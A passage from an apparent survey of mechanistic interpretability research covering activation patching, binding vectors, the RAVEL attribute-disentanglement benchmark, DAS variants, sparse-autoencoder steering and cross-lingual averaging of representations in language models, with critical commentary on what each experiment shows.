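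The terms b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the binding vectors. Nobody can read them off a single activation, but subtraction gives the difference between two of them. For countries it is

Δ_A = average state at the second country − average state at the first country.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference in means from 500 samples with varying names and countries, so that only the change from the first label to the second should remain.

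To exchange the labels of the two countries, the researchers added Δ_A to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand". If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The results for LLaMA 30B matched this prediction almost perfectly: the share of answers that followed the original pairing fell from 99 per cent to 0 for the first person and from 100 per cent to 3 for the second. Exchanging the labels of the two names had the same effect, reducing the shares to 0 and 1 per cent. Exchanging both kinds of label at once should restore the original pairing, and the shares returned to 97 and 99 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

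Accuracy near zero is much more informative here than low accuracy, because with two possible answers, a patch that destroyed the binding information would leave accuracy around 50 per cent. Only exchanging the pairs would bring it to zero. Damage would also not explain why a second exchange reverses the first.

Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the whole state at the first country with the state at the first country in another text, and the model paired the old name with the new country. When they replaced the state at the name as well, the model answered questions about the new name correctly, and its answers about the old name were close to chance. The labels therefore work across texts with different names and countries.

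Differences estimated from one task also work in others. In texts with three pairs, removing the difference between the labels reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). Differences estimated from the same task restored it to 88 per cent, those from texts about favourite foods to 80 per cent, and those from texts about coloured shapes to 71 per cent.

One task didn't fit this account. Feng and Steinhardt gave a 13-billion-parameter instruction-trained model two lettered options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They replaced the states at the last two tokens of each option with those from a prompt with the letters swapped. These tokens were the same in both prompts, but the patch almost completely switched the model's choice of letter. The state at the end of "Negative" must therefore have carried its letter directly, rather than a label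 shared with the letter.

The swap tests don't show whether a binding vector encodes an abstract label or the order of mention, because in every text used for the estimate, one label belongs to the first pair and the other to the second. Feng and Steinhardt tried to rule out position by altering the position information that the model uses when it attends to each token. Exchanging the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect, and exchanging those of the countries had a small effect. But this doesn't remove any information about order that the model had already stored in the vectors.

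### Position, associated word or pointer

Order of mention is a workable way to retrieve a bound word when the list is short. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether it is still enough with 20 groups of words, and compared it with two alternatives. Their sources make the three explanations disagree, as in this shortened example:

| Place | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
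| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from source to base, in a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. If that vector encodes "second place", the model will answer "jam", the word in second place in the base. If it encodes the associated word, "Ann", the model will look up Ann in the base and answer "ale", which is the lexical mechanism. If it points directly to the source's answer, the model will find that word in the base and answer "pie", which the paper calls the reflexive mechanism. If the patch has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

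Earlier studies found that position explained retrieval well with two or three groups, but the evidence was already weaker with seven. With 20, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups, but position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers in the middle. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the predicted position, so the model seems to locate the middle groups only roughly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this imprecision grows with the number of groups, and checked that the length of the text wasn't the cause.

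In the middle of the list, the other two mechanisms compensate. The lexical mechanism dominates if the answer comes last in its group, the pointer mechanism dominates if it comes first, and both contribute if it comes in between. This is probably because these models process text only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. To answer who loves tea, the model therefore needs another way to find "Tim", which the pointer provides. The mixture of the three mechanisms was consistent across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

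They then built a causal model that combines all three. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The score for answering from group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R].

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional prediction, and its width σ depends on the place in the list. Each square bracket is 1 for the group its mechanism selects and 0 for the others. To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches on Gemma-2-2B for every combination of the three groups, which gave 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 average distributions over possible answers. They used 70 per cent of these for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual distributions, where 1 means identical.

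| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, spread over neighbouring groups | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| No position term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combined model does very well, but its lead over the older account depends on how strict a version of that account it is compared with. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a version in which position selects one exact group, and that version does worse than treating all groups as equally likely. If position can spread over neighbouring groups, position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84. The scores also measure how well the model predicts averages over many patches, which are easier to predict than individual answers.

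Adding the three terms is also a simplification, because the mechanisms interact. When the lexical and positional mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker. A nearby pointer suppressed the lexical signal. The sum still fits average behaviour well.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text by inserting filler sentences between the groups, such as remarks that something is a known fact. The balance between the mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times as long. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

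All of these patches copied a whole vector from one source, so they don't show whether a researcher could replace one signal without changing the others.

### When a source can decide

Suppose Gur-Arieh and colleagues had kept the same list in the source and changed only the question, to ask what Joe loves. Position would predict "jam" because Joe is second. The lexical mechanism would also predict "jam", because Joe goes with jam in the base, and so would a pointer to the source's answer. A thousand such successful patches would show that the vector matters, but they wouldn't favour any of the three explanations. A source can distinguish between hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for it.

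Mueller and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied whether language models represent the carried 1 in sums such as 17 + 75 = 92. One set of sources changed the carry and kept other parts of the sum fixed, as in 11 + 71 = 82, which has no carry. Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 92 to 82, but so does copying the tens digit, 8, from the source's answer. DAS appeared to find the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, but it could equally have found the tens digit.

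A different pair of sums separates the two explanations. If the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 30 + 47 = 77, replacing the carry should give 32, whereas replacing the tens digit should give 72. When sources were chosen at random, so that the tens digit no longer followed the carry, the apparent success disappeared. Mueller and colleagues concluded that DAS had probably found the tens digit. More training on the original sources could not have corrected this, because a search guided by outputs cannot distinguish between two variables that always predict the same output.

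Sources that separate the hypotheses a researcher has in mind can still fail to rule out another. In the example about Ann and Tim, a pointer to "pie" predicts the same answer as a vector that already contains "pie". To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to a word absent from the base, such as "cod". A pointer to "cod" would fail because the word isn't in the base, but a vector containing "cod" could still produce it. Gemma-2-2B did not output "cod" when they patched the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The later result shows that the model could output a word missing from the text, so the earlier layer had held a pointer.

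## Separating the attributes of a city

The texts about Ann and Tim supplied the facts that the model had to retrieve. Language models also recall facts from training, and a single word can give access to many of them. After the word "Paris", a model can name the country, the continent or the language, depending on the rest of the prompt. Copying everything the model represents about Tokyo into the state at "Paris" would change all three answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *RAVEL*, where the goal is to find a part of the state that, when copied from another prompt, changes one answer and leaves the others alone. RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models.

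### Changing one attribute

In the benchmark's terms, Paris is an entity and its country is an attribute. Every entity has a value for each attribute that applies to its type.

| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
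| Physical object | 563 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Attribute prompts end where the value of an attribute should come next, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some begin with worked examples, and some imitate the layout of a data file. Entity prompts are sentences from Wikipedia that mention an entity without prompting for any attribute. The base is always an attribute prompt, but the source can be either kind, so a patch often has to work when the source doesn't prompt for the attribute.

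Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on the 2,800 entities and the prompts on which it was most accurate, at 94 to 97 per cent. They patched the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Their "Entity" test uses the training prompt templates with new entities, so a subspace trained on Paris and Tokyo might be tested on Lima. The "Context" test uses the training entities with new templates.

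Three scores measure success for a target attribute A:

For an attribute A, Cause(A) is the share of patches on prompts about A that produce the source entity's value. Iso(A) is the share of patches on prompts about other attributes that leave the base entity's value in place, averaged over those attributes. Disentangle(A) is the average of Cause(A) and Iso(A).

Suppose a rotation turns the state at "Paris" into (2, 5, 1) and the state at "Tokyo" into (7, 3, 4), where the three numbers encode country, language and continent. The target is the country.

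| Numbers copied from Tokyo | New state | Country | Language | Continent | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 5, 1) | France | French | Europe | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| all three | (7, 3, 4) | Japan | Japanese | Asia | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| country and language | (7, 3, 1) | Japan | Japanese | Europe | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| country only | (7, 5, 1) | Japan | French | Europe | 100 | 100 | 100 |

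A patch that does nothing scores 50, the same as one that replaces everything, so a score near 50 is not evidence of partial success. On the real benchmark, the patch that does nothing would score slightly below 50 because the model sometimes gets the original answer wrong.

### Training on what should stay the same

Ordinary DAS trains a country subspace only on prompts that ask for a country. Nothing in that training discourages it from including directions that also change the language. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds prompts about the other attributes. For k attributes, it minimises

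L = L_change(A) + (1/(k−1)) · Σ over A* ≠ A of L_keep(A*).

The first loss is small when the patched model gives the source's value of A, and the others are small when it keeps the base's value of A*. Every patch swaps the same subspace.

Suppose that Tokyo is the source. The training target is "Japan" for the base prompt "Paris is in the country of" and "French" for "People in Paris speak". Since patching the same subspace has to produce both answers, training favours directions that encode the country but not the language.

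Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the two demands as a single rule:

target = γ · q(source) + (1 − γ) · q(base).

Here q is the model's probability distribution over the possible answers, and γ is 1 if the base prompt asks for the target attribute and 0 if it asks for another. The method takes q from the model, so it can train a subspace without a list of correct answers.

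Each patch in multi-task DAS takes its values from one source, in both training and testing, so it isn't a multi-source patch in the strict sense. The method combines many inputs in its search for the subspace, which it fits to thousands of contrasting pairs without averaging or subtracting their activations. The researcher chooses how to weight each demand. Huang and colleagues gave the demand for change the same weight as all the demands for stability together, whereas *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sampled the two kinds of pair at a ratio of five to one to isolate language in Llama-3.1-8B.

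The table compares the methods by their Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | How it chooses what to patch | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | no selection | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | a classifier picks the components that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a classifier picks the features that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
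| Probe | finds a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from reading the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on neurons | learns from patches that should change the answer | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | also learns from patches that should not | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | learns from patches that should change the answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | also learns from patches that should not | 60.1 | 65.6 |

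Multi-task DAS scores highest in both tests, but only 10 to 16 points above a patch with no effect. The sparse autoencoder and the probe score no better than that patch. For the language of unseen cities, the autoencoder's Iso was 92 per cent and its Cause 5 per cent, so it kept the other attributes stable mostly by changing very little. Multi-task DAS has the same problem with unseen verbs, where its subspace for the past tense had an Iso of 88 per cent and a Cause of 1 per cent.

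It did much better on cities. These are the Entity results in per cent:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86 | 67 | 69 | 92 |
| Country | 84 | 30 | 66 | 83 |
| Language | 74 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| Latitude | 63 | 53 | 48 | 91 |
| Longitude | 57 | 50 | 46 | 93 |
| Time zone | 74 | 71 | 62 | 93 |

On average, the additional training raised Iso by 38 points and lowered Cause by 16. Larger subspaces generally raise Cause and lower Iso, changing the target attribute more often but also disturbing more of the others.

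Country and language were hard to separate, as were latitude and longitude, and this held for all five methods that train on labels. Language and continent were easier to separate. Separation also depended on the layer. The Iso score for country rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, and the best Disentangle score came only at layer 16.

### Entangled states or a weak search

When no method can separate two attributes, the model may store them together, or the methods may be unsuited to separating them. Huang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because methods with different training objectives fail on the same pairs. That is reasonable evidence, but all five methods patched a single token in a single layer and looked for single neurons or linear subspaces, so they could all be failing for the same reason.

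Comparing DAS with multi-task DAS shows how easily a method can make attributes look entangled. Both patched the same model at the same site, yet Iso for country rose from 30 per cent with DAS to 83 per cent with multi-task DAS. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the related point that, for a patch along a single direction, the training objective determines where the patch's effect falls among those available at the site.

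The sparse autoencoder also scored low partly because of how Huang and colleagues selected its features. They chose the features that best predicted an attribute, which aren't necessarily the ones that control the answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, instead learns which features to transfer by testing patches. With that procedure, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Disentangle score of about 0.72 for one set of autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with Cause at 0.70 and Iso at 0.74. The model and set-up differ from those in the original comparison, so the gain isn't all due to better selection.

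A third explanation is that the model stores two attributes separately but computes one from the other in a later layer. Suppose a patch changes Paris's country to Japan, and the model then computes the continent from the country. It will answer "Asia", and the benchmark will count this as a failure of isolation even if the patch changed only the country. The benchmark treats the attributes as independent variables, although a city's country determines its continent. Time zones pose a similar problem, because a name such as "Asia/Shanghai" begins with the continent.

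Inference of this kind can't explain latitude and longitude, since neither implies the other. Both are numbers, though, and the model may handle them in a shared subspace. The benchmark's 986 verbs have 986 different past tenses, so verbs don't share a past tense the way many cities share the value "Europe". The state at a verb might encode only which verb it is, with later layers producing the right form. In that case, the state would contain no separate past tense to find.

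Newer models show much the same pattern for cities. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which supplied the test of names and positions, includes a version of the city task that covers continent, country and language. Mueller and colleagues report a single accuracy over equal numbers of patches that should change the answer and patches that should not, so a patch with no effect would again score about 50 per cent. They train DAS on both kinds of patch, as in multi-task DAS.

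| Method | Continent: Gemma-2 2B | Continent: Llama-3.1 8B | Country: Gemma-2 2B | Country: Llama-3.1 8B | Language: Gemma-2 2B | Language: Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, best layer | 85 | 83 | 67 | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| DAS, average over layers | 75 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 62 | 63 |
| Mask on neurons, average | 66 | 68 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 58 |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features, average | 64 | 64 | 49 | 50 | 53 | 55 |

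Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be located and separated. The scores support this well for continent, but the evidence for country and language is weak, even in the best layer. Two families of models gave similar results, which makes it more likely that country and language really overlap, at least at the tokens the researchers patched.

### Letting the search choose the tokens

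The choice of token matters a good deal. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose both the tokens and the subspace.

1. It reads a description of the target, such as "the country of a city", along with the main model's states for the base and source prompts.
2. It pairs tokens in the source with tokens in the base. For "Paris" and "Vienna", it might pair "Paris" with "nna", the last token of "Vienna".
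3. It computes a vector v from the description and the states, and uses it to reflect a shared starting subspace through the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). The directions stay perpendicular, but the subspace can now differ from one attribute to another.
4. It replaces that subspace at the chosen base tokens with its values at the paired source tokens.

As in multi-task DAS, training rewards changing the target attribute and keeping the other attributes stable. The pairing can blend several tokens during training, but the final test allows only one-to-one pairs. In the symmetric version, the network must use the same rule to choose where to read from the source and where to write to the base. The table shows Cause and Iso in Llama 3 8B.

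| Entity type | Multi-task DAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 56 / 78 | 71 / 94 | 77 / 91 |
| Nobel laureate | 56 / 94 | 55 / 95 | 59 / 88 |
| Occupation | 51 / 88 | 50 / 99 | 47 / 89 |
| Physical object | 85 / 98 | 93 / 97 | 95 / 98 |
| Verb | 74 / 80 | 93 / 99 | 42 / 83 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

HyperDAS improved both Cause and Iso for cities, which is good evidence that the earlier failure was partly due to the method. But it still found very similar subspaces for latitude and longitude, which fits the view that the model itself handles them together.

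A search this flexible can also succeed without separating any attributes. If the second network can detect which attribute the base prompt is about, it can score perfectly by copying the whole state when that is the target attribute and doing nothing otherwise. This amounts to moving γ, in Muratore and Mathis's rule, from the training target into the patch. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the words that name the attribute in the base prompt from the second network. I doubt that this fully solves the problem, because in prompts with worked examples the attribute appears before the entity, so the main model's state at the entity may already contain it.

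The symmetric version is a useful check on this because a concept should be read from and written to the place where the model stores it. With city names of three tokens, the unrestricted version usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. Requiring symmetry took the Disentangle score for cities from 82 to 84, but it cut the Cause score for verbs from 93 to 42 per cent. The original verb score therefore depends on reading in one place and writing in another, so it is poor evidence that the model stores a verb's past tense separately from its other forms.

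### Separate features with shared effects

The methods described so far learn which part of a state to patch by testing its effects. Many researchers instead look for features that respond to a concept and assume that these features also control it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this assumption on four concepts: sentiment, subject domain, grammatical voice and tense. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar, labeled each sentence for all four concepts, and controlled how strongly two of the concepts were correlated. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

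The features looked well separated by the usual measures. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was generally spread over several features, and a classifier needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. For each value of a concept, such as "positive" or "science", the researchers took the feature that correlated with it most strongly. They steered the model by setting that feature to five times its highest value in the training data, then used probes on the final layer to see which concepts had changed.

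Let Δ_i(j) be the change in value j after steering the feature for value i. Two ratios summarise the results:

selectivity of feature i = |Δ_i(i)| / Σ_j |Δ_i(j)|
independence of value i = |Δ_i(i)| / Σ_j |Δ_j(i)|,

where j runs over the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity is high when a feature has few side effects, and independence is high when other features have little influence on a value. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models, and average independence from 0.23 to 0.76.

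These ratios look worse than they are, because each compares one intended effect with the sum of seven to nine unintended ones (the four concepts have eleven values in total). If a feature has a selectivity of 0.5 and eight other values to disturb, its average side effect is a quarter as large as its main effect, which is still far from clean control. A few features did better, with selectivity as high as 1.29.

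Mueller, Lee and colleagues report selectivity only at five times a feature's maximum activation, a steering strength that may push the model into states that no sentence produces. Probes also measure what the final layer represents, and a change there may not change the model's words. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting correlations than evidence of how much ordinary steering would affect other concepts.

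The researchers also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 over strengths from 0.1 to 5, so the features hardly interacted. Steering them still had side effects. For example, if steering the past-tense feature raises the score for "science" by 2 and steering the positive-sentiment feature raises it by 3, steering both may raise it by 5, even though neither should affect it.

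## Averaging over inputs that share a concept: word meaning across languages

Averaging relies on the choice of source inputs to isolate a concept, whereas the methods for separating a city's attributes search for the part of a state that carries it. Dumas and colleagues used averaging to test whether a language model stores a word's meaning separately from its language. They began with the single-source patch that changes the model's output from the Chinese word for "lemon" to "libro", and repeated it at every layer of Llama 2 7B.

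### When language and meaning arrive

Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, in 200 pairs of prompts built from 41 source meanings and 38 base meanings. Every source translated from German to Italian and every base from French to Chinese. The most likely output depended on the layer:

| Layer patched | Output | Meaning from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
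| 0–11 | Chinese word for "lemon" | base | base |
| 12–16 | "limone" | base | source |
| 17–31 | "libro" | source | source |

In layers 12 to 16, the last token's state specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain the word's meaning, so the remaining layers take "lemon" from the base prompt and express it in Italian. From layer 17, the state contains both. Before layer 12 it seems to contain neither, since Dumas and colleagues could replace it with the state from a prompt of random words in random languages without lowering accuracy.

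The output "limone" combines a meaning from one prompt with a language from the other, but two hypotheses can explain it. The model may have one representation of "book" for all languages, which it expresses in the language the prompt requires. Or it may have only language-bound representations, such as "the German word for book", and look up the Italian equivalent of a German word. In both cases, it could determine the output language before the word. With ten languages, the first hypothesis requires ten mappings from meanings to words, one per language, while the second requires 90 mappings between languages, one for each ordered pair.

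### Translating an average

To change the meaning but keep the base's output language, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated. Information moves from this position to the end of the prompt over several layers, roughly 16 to 20, so they replaced the state at every layer from j onward. With a single German source, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" whenever j was 15 or lower. This result fits both hypotheses, because a model with language-bound meanings could use its German-to-Chinese route.

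The multi-source patch was meant to decide between them. Its five source prompts all translate "book", with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The base prompt still translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. At each layer α from j onward, the inserted state is

h_new(α) = (1/5) · [ h_s1(α) + h_s2(α) + h_s3(α) + h_s4(α) + h_s5(α) ].

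If meaning and language add together, the model should still translate this average well. If meanings are instead tied to particular languages, Dumas and colleagues expected the probability of the right Chinese word to fall. Over 200 prompt pairs, that probability stayed high when patching started at layer 15 or earlier, and it was higher than with one source. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote.

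Averaging helped because the languages varied, not because it smoothed out the quirks of individual prompts. When Dumas and colleagues averaged over five sets of example translations that all went from German to Italian, they found no gain. They suggest that some languages lead the model to the right meaning more reliably than others, whereas another German prompt adds nothing new.

The choice of languages is flawed because Chinese is both an input language in the source prompts and the output language of the base prompt, so one source prompt contains the word that the model is supposed to produce. *When Meanings Meet* avoids this by excluding English and both of the base prompt's languages from the source prompts. It averages over up to 42 language pairs in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, and tests 256 pairs of nouns, including abstract ones. For most combinations of languages,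 the patched model produced the source word about as accurately as it normally translated that word, or more accurately, so averaging can work even when no source prompt contains the answer.

Native speakers who inspected the outputs for that study found that some of the gain came from resolving ambiguous words rather than from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model could output "avocado" when the dataset's answer was "attorney", and the patch changed the output to "attorney". The patched model also translated the French "tour" as "tower", where the unpatched model had copied the word. Other languages rarely share a word's double meaning, so averaging over them favours the meaning they have in common. This would also explain the result of the German-to-Italian control, because five prompts containing the same ambiguous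 German word share its ambiguity. With French or Spanish input, patching caused more errors on the least frequent words than ordinary translation did.

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether the average is usable outside translation. They gave the model a list of words with definitions, ending in a new word such as "ant", and replaced that word's state at every layer with an average for "book" to see whether the model would define a book instead. They used a separate language model to score how close in meaning each definition was to reference definitions. The patched model scored about as well as when it received the word itself, or better, and averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using one. Averages from translation prompts worked about as well as averages from definition prompts. The result makes it unlikely that the average merely triggers a stored translation,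 although a definition can score well and still contain mistakes.

Averaging over languages also improved results in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, the last of which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The stage that produces "limone" was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that those models compute language and meaning at more similar depths.

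### Whether the average proves separate storage

Dumas and colleagues conclude that these models use meanings that don't depend on language. The average is weaker evidence for this than it looks. With the interaction term included, the mean over k languages for a concept C is

m + u(C) + (1/k) · Σ v(ℓi) + (1/k) · Σ r(C, ℓi).

If the five interactions in the last term have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their average is about 45 per cent as long as one of them (1/√5). Averaging therefore removes much of any entanglement before the later layers receive the state. Successful translation shows that the shared part, u(C), is enough to produce the word, but the interactions may still be large, and may still affect the model's output in an ordinary run.

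Even fully language-bound meanings might survive averaging. If the five states had nothing in common, their average would still contain each at a fifth of its strength, and the German-to-Chinese and Dutch-to-Chinese routes would still favour the same Chinese word. Their errors would differ, so this too could look like a majority vote. Only experiments can show whether such weak signals would be enough, particularly as the average may be a state that no single input produces. Dumas and colleagues assumed that the signals would interfere with each other, but they didn't test the method on a network known to have language-bound meanings.

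The experiments show that language and meaning can each be changed without the other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. The output "limone" changes the language but keeps the meaning, and the Chinese word for "book" changes the meaning but keeps the language. But Dumas and colleagues changed the language at the end of the prompt and the meaning at the word being translated. The model evidently holds the two in different places for part of the computation, which is a weaker claim than that they occupy separate subspaces within one vector. To test the stronger claim, a researcher could patch the last token from layer 17 onward, where it contains both, and try to replace the meaning without the language.

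The choice of words also made success more likely. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from 200 picturable words in a list of basic English, and most languages have words for such things as a book or a lemon. They did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Even a meaning that several languages share need not be neutral between them. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, including bilingual ones that learned English and one of eight other languages, and compared their representations of 1,000 English concepts. The second language shifted the English concepts, on average most strongly in the middle layers, and different languages could shift the same concept in opposite directions.

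### A different order in factual recall

Recalling a fact in another language also requires the model to combine content with an output language. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched the last token's state from English prompts into prompts in other languages. For example, the source prompt could be "France's capital is" and the base prompt a Spanish sentence asking for the official language of France. In the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models, these patches often produced the source's answer in the base's language, here "París" with its Spanish accent. The patched state therefore encoded the relation "capital of" but not yet the output language.

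To find out when the activations start to carry the output language, Fierro and colleagues used prompts with the same relation but different countries. If the base prompt asks in Spanish for the capital of Germany, patching just before the model retrieves the answer gives the English spelling "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín". The patched activation already carries the output language at that point, but the answer still depends on the country in the base prompt.

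Both research groups describe this as the opposite of the order in translation, where language comes before meaning, but the experiments time different things. In the translation experiments, source and base have the same relation, "translate this word", so a patch can't show when that relation appears. In both tasks, the content of the answer appears after the language, so a single order of relation, then language, then answer would fit both sets of results.

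The order in which relation and language reach the last token seems to depend on the architecture. In mT5, which has separate networks for processing the input and generating the output, both reached it at about the same depth. Patches in mT5 rarely produced an answer that combined the relation from one prompt with the language from the other, and Fierro and colleagues could not tell whether relation and language were entangled.

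### Averaging differences

Researchers can also average the differences between states. After "The hot dog was", the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 continues with food, and after "The cold dog was" it continues with a shivering animal. Subtracting one state from the other isolates what distinguishes them, but that includes temperature as well as food. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, therefore proposes subtracting several baselines that aren't food, such as angry, small and pet dogs, and averaging the results:

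d = (1/3) · [ (h_hot − h_angry) + (h_hot − h_small) + (h_hot − h_pet) ]
  = h_hot − (1/3) · (h_angry + h_small + h_pet).

Anger and small size each appear in just one baseline, so the average reduces each to a third of its strength, and more baselines would reduce them further. The second line of the formula shows that the state for "hot dog" enters at full strength, so everything that sets it apart from the baselines survives. That includes edibility, but also any trace of heat and the fact that it isn't an animal. Tuomi is therefore too optimistic in arguing that edibility survives because it is the one difference that all the contrasts share.

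To see which words the averaged direction favours, Tuomi multiplied it by the matrix that turns a model's final state into scores for the next token. With five baselines (cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs), the highest-ranked food word at the token "dog" rose from 17th to 3rd in Pythia-1.4B and from 60th to 20th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A trained probe could tell the two kinds of dog apart almost perfectly in both models, so averaging made existing information easier to read. In Phi-2, "fried" already ranked first with one baseline.

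Tuomi then tested how the difference between the "hot dog" and "cold dog" states affects Phi-2's predictions. Tuomi built three more directions by subtracting averages: edible nouns minus objects such as rocks and chairs, pets minus the same objects, and hot things minus cold things. Tuomi then moved the "cold dog" state towards "hot dog" along each direction at layer 20 and measured the probability of food words as a share of the combined probability of food and animal words.

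| What changed | Food share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| More edible | 0.03 |
| Less like a pet | 0.01 |
| Hotter | 0.00 |
| More edible and less like a pet | 0.98 |
| The full difference | 1.00 |

The model had to both treat the dog as edible and stop treating it as a pet. Averaging over dogs can't remove the pet concept, since every baseline is an animal. The jump from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.98 is weaker evidence of an interaction than it looks, because the share can't go below 0 or above 1, which distorts sums. If the starting share were about six in a million, which would also round to 0.00, the two effects could add on a log-odds scale. The test also covers only one pair of prompts in one model, and Tuomi selected the paper's examples from several hundred readings.

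The words that a direction favours depend on the network. Tuomi compared five versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights, using single pairs of prompts for sentiment, temperature, time and nationality. Any two versions shared few of their ten most favoured tokens, with an average overlap of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, the direction raised words for the correct side of the contrast above words for the opposite side. All five versions therefore learned similar distinctions, but a list of top words from one network is a poor description of what another has learned.

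### The same task in another format

Directions can also change within one network when the prompt's format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) examined this with function vectors in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few attention heads that drive a task the model infers from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, the researchers scrambled the examples, pairing "house" with "cold" for instance, and then inserted each head's average output from intact prompts, one head at a time. They kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer.

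They chose a second set of heads by a criterion that does not depend on the answer. For every pair of prompts, they measured how similar a head's two outputs were, then checked whether similarity was higher when the prompts shared a task, whatever their format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector, where "concept" means a relation such as "opposite of". The experiments covered seven relations and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The prompt formats were open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

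Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors were much more similar across the two formats. The top five heads selected by the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models.

Opiełka and colleagues then used both kinds of vector for steering. Their test prompts mixed examples of English opposites with examples of translation into French, and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The table shows the tokens whose probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for "opposite of".

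| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
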